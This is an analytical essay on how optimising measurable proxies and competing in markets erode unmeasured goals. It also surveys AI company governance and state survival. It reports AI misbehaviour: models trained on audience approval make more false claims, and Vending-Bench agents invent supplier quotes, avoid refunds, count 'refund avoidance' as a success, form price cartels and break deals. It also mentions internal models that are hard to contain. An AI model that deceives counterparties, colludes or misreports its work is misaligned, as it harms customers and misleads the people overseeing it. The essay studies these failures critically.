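In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem with human workers. They argued that employers often pay fixed wages instead of rewarding good results because rewarding one part of a job can draw effort away from parts that nobody can measure. Critics of paying teachers by test scores, for example, expected teachers to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

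In one version of the model, a homeowner hires a builder. The builder spends t₁ hours on things that nobody can measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail, and t₂ hours on finishing on time. The homeowner sees a signal x, which depends on t₂ and some random error, and pays αx + β, where α is the strength of the incentive and β is a fixed fee. The finished job is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the homeowner.

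Holmstrom and Milgrom assume both tasks are equally tiring, so the builder cares only about total hours. They also assume the builder will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and divide them however the homeowner asks. Finally, they assume that B(0, t₂) = 0, meaning that a job done without care is worthless however punctual it is.

If α is positive, only time spent on punctuality earns the builder extra money, so the builder spends no time on care and the job is worth nothing. If α is zero, the builder receives a fixed fee and follows the homeowner's instructions. A fixed fee is therefore the best contract, even if the builder does not mind financial risk.

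The result changes if the tasks help each other. If teaching basic skills makes creative thinking easier to teach, rewarding the first can increase both. An employer can also give measurable tasks to one worker and unmeasurable tasks to another, so a bonus for the first does not distract the second.

An AI system does not get tired, but its tasks can still compete for its limited computing budget and its customers' limited attention. An AI that follows instructions without trying to raise a score is like the builder on a fixed fee, while one that has learned only to raise a score is like a builder who will do nothing without a bonus. The homeowner could not fix that second problem by removing the bonus.

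The damage is usually less extreme than in the builder's case. Suppose a hearing clinic has ten hours of staff time a day. It spends h hours on selling, which it measures, and the remaining 10 − h on fitting devices well, which it does not measure. The value of the day's work is √h + √(10 − h), so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before.

| Hours on the measured task | Hours on the unmeasured task | Measured result | Total value |
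|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A clinic that starts with two hours of selling gains by paying more attention to its measure. Going from five hours to seven loses only 2 per cent of the value, which a manager might never notice. Going to ten loses 29 per cent, mostly in the last hour, so optimising the measure more strongly does more harm. An AI scheduler could continue to ten hours where a busy manager might stop at seven.

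Greater productivity can hide the loss. If AI gives the clinic the equivalent of twenty hours and spends them all on selling, the value is √20, or 4.47, the same as the clinic achieved with ten hours split evenly. The owners would see no decline, although splitting the twenty hours evenly would have produced a value of 6.32.

### Attributes the proxy leaves out

In the clinic, neglect can only reduce fitting to zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models cases where the damage can go further. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the proxy the AI optimizes includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. Because an omitted attribute adds nothing to the proxy, the AI gains by taking resources from it. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its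 lowest possible level.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. An AI that maximises only revenue and engagement may at first raise the total, since 5 units of each attribute would make 20. But it gets the most revenue and engagement combined at about 7.1 units each, which leaves no diversity or well-being. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

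Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, an AI that fully optimises any fixed, incomplete proxy for a person's utility eventually reduces that utility without limit. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This can hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough to cause such a loss. A law that sets a minimum standard for an omitted attribute could therefore limit the damage, as the floor of zero hours does in the clinic.

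The proof also assumes that the AI eventually does as well as possible on the proxy. A weaker system might stop while it was still doing good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. An AI could keep every attribute the proxy omits at its current level, so that any gain on the proxy would be a real gain. To do this, it would need to know which attributes to leave alone. People could also keep revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. That works if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

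### Health costs as a measure of need

Obermeyer and co-authors documented a harmful proxy in a 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems wanted to offer extra care to the patients who needed it most. A widely used algorithm ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, because sicker patients generally cost more. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

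Without this gap, Black patients would have made up 46.5 per cent of those the algorithm selected for extra help, rather than 17.7 per cent. More accurate cost forecasts would not have removed the gap, because cost was the wrong thing to forecast.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which found the same problem in its own national data. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. New York's regulators also wrote to the maker's owner, UnitedHealth, about the algorithm. People could correct this proxy because they had separate data on patients' health. A company that records only sales has no comparable data on whether its customers can hear.

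### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win customers, voters and attention would make them less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two statements for the same election candidate or two social media posts about the same news story. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

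GPT-4o then checked new messages for false claims and other problems. The table gives results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of the time.

| Task and model | Share of contests won | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
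| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One product was a protective case for a watch, and the trained model advertised its "soft and flexible silicone material" although the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check the claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might punish invented claims.

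Some of the increases are small. Llama's extra misrepresentation in sales amounts to about three more pitches in every 1,024, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is much harder to attribute to chance.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Persuasiveness rose more consistently. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

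Sellers cannot all increase their share of customers, so if every seller trained its model this way, the gains would largely cancel out while any extra misrepresentation remained.

### Agents told to maximise a bank balance

Backlund and Petersson created *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether AI agents could stay coherent over long tasks. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business, in which each job is simple but mistakes can build up. Its successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. The headline score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so a refund lowers the score unless it leads to later sales.

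TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 pressed a supplier for discounts by citing lower quotes that it had made up. It also avoided paying refunds and, in an end-of-year review quoted by Claude World, counted "refund avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. When it competed against other agents, it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism.

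Later models did not steadily improve or worsen. Andon Labs, the testing company that runs the benchmark, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and showed none of its predecessors' deception or power-seeking, but also earned less. Honesty may not explain the whole drop in earnings, because Opus 4.8 also coped badly with agents that tried to exploit it. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

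Claude Opus 5 then set a record average final balance of $11,182 in a contest with rival agents. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals.

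These agents were told to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, which could reasonably be read as permission to use ruthless tactics. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* also reports that the models identified their setting as a simulation, so they might behave differently with real customers. The results are still relevant to a company that gives an AI a profit target and assumes that it will infer the company's other goals. Most owners would also want to avoid fraud and illegal cartels, but the score doesn't account for either.

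### How competition favours what people can count

Competition can make a proxy's faults worse when customers see only what the proxy measures. Suppose one clinic divides its ten hours evenly between a measured task and an unmeasured one, while another spends all ten on the measured task. The first clinic provides more total value, 4.47 against 3.16, but scores only 2.24 on the measured task against its rival's 3.16. If patients choose by that score, the first clinic has to copy its rival or lose them.

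If patients can tell after a month which devices work well, competition may instead help the better clinic, which could offer a free trial to reveal its quality. This would not protect people who are not customers, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory.

Investors and employers also find measurable aims easier to compare and reward. The fixed pay that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend may lower measured output, so a company using it could look worse than its rivals even when it provides more value. Revising the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, takes time, and a company that slows its AI down to do this may lose sales to one that doesn't.

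AI developers face a similar comparison. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a test of AI vending operations, notes that benchmarks in which agents run a business score them mainly on accumulated economic results. A developer that makes its model more honest may therefore see it fall in the rankings, as happened with Opus 4.8.

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how these pressures could add up across a society. Machine learning can try huge numbers of strategies and keep those that raise a measure, so it is better suited to persuading people to vote for a candidate than to helping them decide whether they should. Christiano expects people to correct bad proxies for a while, until the system becomes too complex for human reasoning and the corrections depend on trial and error too. Companies would then raise profits mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing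 regulators, extorting and stealing. Countries that tried to stop would fall behind economically and militarily.

The scenario assumes that researchers fail to solve intent alignment. In the comments on the post, Christiano wrote that in the median outcome, people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that fairly well-aligned AI would help people build better-aligned AI and largely reverse harms such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks. This would work only if people kept enough power to change course and wanted to use it even when the manipulation was profitable.

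*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about. It interprets the argument as requiring the gap between easily measured goals and other goals to be much larger for machine learning than for human institutions. The example of teachers and test scores suggests that human institutions already have such a gap. The experiments with audiences and vending machines show that AI can exploit a measure, but they do not compare AI with people in the same job.

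### Goals and criteria in plain language

Current AI models can follow a goal that nobody has turned into a number. The board of a hearing-aid company could tell its AI to help people follow conversations again and never to sell them a device they do not need. A capable model would not count a hearing aid left in a drawer as a success, and it could check with the board when the two instructions conflict. Giving the AI the goal itself avoids much of what is lost when a measurable proxy replaces it.

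Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 even though its target rewarded deception, which is some evidence that a model can respect values its target omits. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 behaved worse under the same kind of target, so a company cannot assume that the next version of its AI will behave as well as the current one. A better test of the board's approach would give an agent a written goal, such as running an honest shop that covers its costs, and see how well it kept to that goal while rivals maximised profit.

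Instructions may also weaken if later training rewards something else. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, but false claims still became more common in most of their main tests. Their models were tiny by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may follow instructions more reliably, but a company that keeps training its AI on sales cannot rely on an instruction to protect everything else.

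Developers can also train a model on written criteria by listing what a good answer should do, having another model grade each answer against the list, and rewarding high grades. Such grading can work well. In El and Zou's checks for harmful messages, GPT-4o's judgements, based on written descriptions of each problem, matched human judgements in 88 of 100 cases. It did worst on encouragement of unsafe behaviour, where it missed four of the ten messages that people considered harmful.

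If a company penalised its AI for every message that such a grader caught, the AI would learn to avoid those messages but could keep writing the kind the grader missed. El and Zou suggest using checks like these during training, but warn that individual checks cannot cover every kind of misbehaviour. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, a longer list of criteria raises J, the number of attributes the AI takes into account, but J may still be smaller than L. Longer lists should still help, especially if people keep reading the AI's messages and adding criteria for what the grader missed.

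## Whether AI companies' missions survive competition

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable AI systems, both say their mission is to benefit humanity. They also compete hard for customers, researchers and computing power. As with corporate social responsibility, the best evidence of a real choice of goals would be a case where one of them lost profit by following its mission and stayed in business.

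### OpenAI's charter and foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, it defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and said it was concerned that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival qualified, and it has continued to compete.

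In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capping investors' returns and leaving the non-profit's board in control. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

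Fortune attributes Altman's dismissal partly to safety concerns, while an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. The directors had the right to dismiss him but could not make the staff stay, and another company was ready to hire them. Competition for workers had taken away much of the board's real authority, though its legal powers had not changed.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone acting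 for him decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that this was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly giving out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill thinks the potential profits could dazzle them. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

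### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The business judgment rule gives directors of an ordinary company less freedom when someone offers to buy it. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. The price was so high, on his account, that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation can give more weight to other concerns. However, experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures the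 public benefit.

Anthropic has also separated votes from ownership. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but both hold shares without general voting rights.

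The trust could lose its majority on the board. For one specific seat of the four it fills, if the trust elects a director or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. If the employees rejected the trust's candidate, the founders could combine their three seats with that fourth one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

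| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The foundation elects all of them | The trust elects four, the founders three |
| Who can resist that choice | Staff, by threatening to leave | A board committee and the employees, for one of the trust's four seats |
| What outside shareholders can do | They cannot appoint or remove directors | They cannot outvote united founders |
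| Who can stop a release | The chief executive or the foundation's safety committee | Commentators disagree about how clearly the filing settles this |

On the last point, the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to Anthropic's board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does identify who can pause a release, but asks whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can choose directors and advise, but it relies on those directors to act.

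Critics once worried more about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. Shortly before the share offering, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders override the trust, but noted that the trust agreement was not public.

Whatever that agreement allows, the founders now have strong protection from shareholders who want more profit. Like the protection from takeovers that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied, it is limited as evidence because it gives people discretion without determining how they will use it. The protection also may not last. If the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their special share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the share disappears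 once most of the founders have left, and directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. Investors could not easily replace the board quickly, but they would have more votes than they do today.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Both companies have published rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic wrote in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares this commitment to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens. A longtime critic reported hearing Anthropic employees describe the policy as binding in this way more than a dozen times.

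By 2025 both companies had added exceptions for competition. In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

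Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to. It would then acknowledge the danger publicly and urge the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI's exception, which depended on a rival's release, Anthropic's could apply when a rival was still on track to pass the threshold.

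The argument for such exceptions is that a second unsafe model adds less danger than the first. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 per cent when every developer has good safeguards, 6 per cent when one does not, and 6.5 per cent when two do not. The first developer to drop its safeguards adds 5 percentage points of risk, but the second adds only half a point, because attackers can already use the first model. If the second developer would lose most of its customers by keeping its safeguards, it may reasonably decide that avoiding the extra half point isn't worth the loss.

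When several developers reason this way, however, the least careful one influences what all the others do. Each company's leaders still formally control its safeguards, but a rival's decision can lead them to change those safeguards. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect by keeping its safeguards above the rival's level and ruling out a meaningful increase in overall risk. They still allow weaker safeguards than OpenAI would have chosen without competition.

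Anthropic weakened its commitment further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the general promise to pause. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* that the company would now consider a delay if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

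Anthropic had raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the promise, whereas the whole company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, so lack of money does not explain the change. Its leaders seem to have worried more about falling behind, although they may also have come to believe that a pause by one company would make nobody safer. On that view, dropping the promise served the mission, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company acted for that reason or gave way to competition.

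The new policy added public reports on risk and plans for outside review, so it was not weaker in every respect. By the time of its share offering, Anthropic was willing to admit outside evaluators on its own initiative, but as Mowshowitz reads the filing, the rest of its plan for slowing AI progress depended on the whole industry. The promises that remained tended to be those that would put the company at the least disadvantage against its rivals.

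### The dispute with the Pentagon

Also in February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its demand that the US military, a powerful customer, promise not to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would not accept restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that also discourages defence contractors from using Claude.

The aim clearly changed what the company did. The disputed contract was worth up to $200 million, a little over 1 per cent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The designation put more revenue at risk, because many of Anthropic's other customers also work for the Pentagon. But the refusal may have won Anthropic some customers and helped it recruit, so the net effect on the company is unknown.

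Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

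The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. If other governments reason the same way, a developer that keeps the power to enforce its values after a sale will be at a disadvantage against one that gives up that power.

Anthropic's refusal may have changed little about what the military could do. Within hours of the Pentagon's announcement in February, Altman said OpenAI would supply models for classified networks. He said the agreement included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits work, Anthropic's stand may have helped a rival obtain them; otherwise, the Pentagon simply found another supplier. Anthropic passes the survival test so far, but whether it passes the outcomes test depends on what the military does with models from Anthropic's rivals.

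### Models held back from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

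Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else only until 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It has kept part of the restriction since then. In November it released one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

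A company that cared only about profit might have restricted Mythos Preview in much the same way. If criminals had used the model to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and lost customers. Anthropic's lead also reduced the revenue it risked by waiting, because customers who could not get the model had nowhere better to go. The case would be stronger evidence that Anthropic will give up profit for its mission if it had kept the restriction after a rival began selling an equally capable model to everyone.

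A comfortable lead may not explain more recent restraint as well. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

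Each company knows that the other has such models, so holding one back risks letting the other sell first. But a model that its developer cannot control may also be a bad product, so even a profit-seeking company would hesitate to sell it. Companies also face competitive pressure over models they keep internal. Staff have debated using future models only internally, where they could still speed up research. Mowshowitz describes using AI to build better AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

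### How long the money and the lead might last

These episodes can be read as evidence that companies at the frontier have real discretion. Anthropic refused a government's terms, withheld a product for two months and still completed the largest share offering on record. Investors bought the shares knowing that the founders and trust could put other aims before profit.

Alternatively, the companies may be able to afford their missions only while investors expect enormous growth. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 per cent, or about $1.8 billion. If restraint cut its revenue by 30 per cent and its expenses did not change, it would lose roughly $3.2 billion a quarter. The $117 billion that Zinner says the company kept from its share sales could cover such losses for about nine years.

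Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The total is almost eight times what the company raised. Anthropic orders computing capacity well before it expects to need it, so a long pause would leave it paying for machines that earned less than planned. Each of these contracts raises the minimum profit the company needs to survive, which leaves its leaders fewer options later.

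A company's lead over its rivals matters separately from its funding. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when capital was plentiful, and made leading the field one of the conditions for a future delay. That supports the second reading for pauses. The Pentagon dispute supports the first, because Anthropic has kept fighting despite an adverse ruling and a quarter in which, by Mowshowitz's account, it struggled relative to OpenAI. A company can refuse one kind of use and still improve its models for everyone else, but it may lose the whole market if it pauses training.

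OpenAI and Anthropic are only two companies, both in an extraordinary boom, so their record cannot show how often missions survive competition. Developers that failed early because of their missions would be missing from the comparison. There is also no company with the same models and money but no mission to compare them with. Google comes closest, and it publishes a safety framework too, although it belongs to an ordinary corporation. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety work may therefore be what any large developer would do to protect its reputation.

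AI companies' missions are also unusually compatible with competing. Anthropic's mission includes developing advanced AI, so its leaders can treat almost anything that keeps it at the frontier, including faster research and more computing power, as serving humanity. A company that gives hearing aids to people who cannot pay has no such overlap between its mission and what helps it compete, and few investors would risk $100 billion to find out whether it could survive.

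## What states pursue besides security

Governments may have no more choice of goals than companies if rival countries can overpower any state that spends money on anything other than its own strength.

The best-known case that rivalry limits states in this way is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself. Waltz argued that states become more alike through selection, as those that ignore the balance of power lose ground or disappear, and through imitation, as states copy the methods of the most successful. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871, for example, France extended conscription, and Japan later rebuilt its general staff on Prussian lines.

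*Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer 2009) explains that Waltz did not assume leaders were rational. He expected states to act unstrategically quite often and to suffer for it, which resembles Alchian's account of firms. Waltz also left states a good deal of choice, because he thought their aims beyond survival could range from conquering the world to being left alone. Security in his theory works like the minimum profit a company has to earn, so a state's freedom to pursue other aims depends on how much security it has beyond that minimum.

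### How often states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, reports that from 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now, so a typical state's risk of dying was about 0.5 per cent a year. By comparison, about half of new American businesses close within five years. Waltz himself accepted that states die far less often than firms.

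Selection would push states towards seeking power if weak states were the ones that died. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival. The states most at risk were buffer states, which lie between two rivals that each fear the other will seize the buffer. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland, one such state, between 1772 and 1795. A government cannot choose its neighbours, so these deaths do little to favour one set of goals over another.

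In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) also included territories that governed themselves without diplomatic recognition. He found that strength was unrelated to state death and that states that won conflicts did not last longer. A review from the peace research institute PRIO notes that the book also supports the idea that defeat makes state death more likely.

None of this shows that a state can safely disarm. If every country armed just enough to deter its neighbours, countries in dangerous places would have larger armies than countries in safe places, but both would survive equally often. A researcher comparing them would find no link between military strength and survival, even if any country that dropped its defences would be invaded.

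The risk has been much lower since 1945, and Fazal found that violent state death had virtually ceased. At the earlier rate, about one state would disappear each year, given how many more states there are today. According to The Economist, perhaps 1 per cent of the world's people changed rulers through conquest in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. Over a recent 40-year period, excluding Ukraine, fewer than 100,000 people did, or about 0.001 per cent.

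Fazal attributes the decline in conquest mainly to a norm against it, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter. She adds that nuclear weapons made great powers more cautious and that trade gave countries access to resources they might once have fought for. Selection among states has therefore been weak partly because powerful states were willing to enforce the norm, and that willingness can change. Fazal warns in *Conquests Are Back* (2025) that the norm is crumbling.

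### What states spend

Military spending was 2.5 per cent of the world's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025, the highest share since 2009, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. Governments spent an average of 6.9 per cent of their budgets on the military. Rich countries spend much more on social programmes, which include pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. Public social spending averaged about 21 per cent of GDP among OECD members in 2022, according to the OECD's *Social spending*.

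The table combines SIPRI's military figures for 2025 with preliminary OECD figures for social spending, all as shares of GDP.

| Country | Military spending | Public social spending |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | No army | 12.6% (2022) |
| Mexico | 0.7% | 10.0% (2023) |
| Switzerland | 0.8% | 16.0% (2024) |
| South Korea | 2.6% | 15.3% (2024) |
| Israel | 7.8% | 16.3% (2023) |

Israel spends a larger share of its GDP on both defence and welfare than Mexico does, so countries with small armies don't necessarily have large welfare states. How rich a country is, how old its people are and how well it collects taxes can affect its welfare spending more than how much it spends on defence.

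Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, after a civil war, and has survived without one. When rebels invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, the Organization of American States intervened and the United States supplied Costa Rica with aircraft. A state can evidently survive without copying its neighbours' armies, at least in a region where stronger states discourage invasion. Costa Rica's social spending is well below the OECD average, although that measure excludes most spending on education.

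Ukraine, which has been fighting a Russian invasion since 2022, is at the other extreme. Its military spending reached 40 per cent of GDP and 63 per cent of government spending in 2025. SIPRI's figures imply that the government spent about $49 billion on everything else, slightly less than the $52.2 billion that foreign partners contributed to its budget. Even under acute threat, a state can keep paying pensions and teachers if its allies cover the cost.

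Other European states are also spending more on defence. In June 2025 every NATO member except Spain pledged to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS 2026) explains that at least 3.5 per cent must go to core defence and up to 1.5 per cent can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. In July 2026 NATO said the total was already around 4 per cent. Only Poland, Latvia and Lithuania had met the 3.5 per cent target in 2025, according to Ahram Online's *NATO says defense spending rose 20 percent last year*.

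Some of the increase may come from relabelling existing spending. SIPRI notes that NATO has given little guidance on what counts as defence-related spending, and that Italy reportedly tried to include a bridge to Sicily. The spending target is a proxy for security, so countries can meet it without becoming safer.

The pledge limits what governments can spend on other aims, but by less than it first appears. EPRS cites an estimate that reaching 3.5 per cent would raise the EU's yearly defence spending from €381 billion to about €635 billion. EUbusiness' *Finland, France and Austria spend most on social benefits in the EU* (2025) reports that EU countries spent €4,925 billion on social benefits in 2024. The extra €254 billion for defence is about 5 per cent of that amount.

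Governments have paid for military spending in different ways. Germany exempted military spending above 1 per cent of GDP from its limit on borrowing. Britain cut aid to poorer countries, whose people cannot vote in British elections. SIPRI found that Russia's civilian social budget had shrunk steadily since 2022, while its social spending connected with the military had grown every year.

### Welfare and the vote as tools of competition

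The size of the welfare state does not prove that governments chose it freely. Healthy, educated people can earn more, pay more tax and operate better weapons. Schools may pay for themselves, as free repairs did for the hearing-aid company.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers bargained with their subjects because they needed men and money for their wars, and the people who could supply them were able to resist. In his account, rulers gave merchants, landowners and later ordinary citizens a say in return for taxes and military service. These bargains became lasting institutions, and states that mobilised their people well outlasted many that did not.

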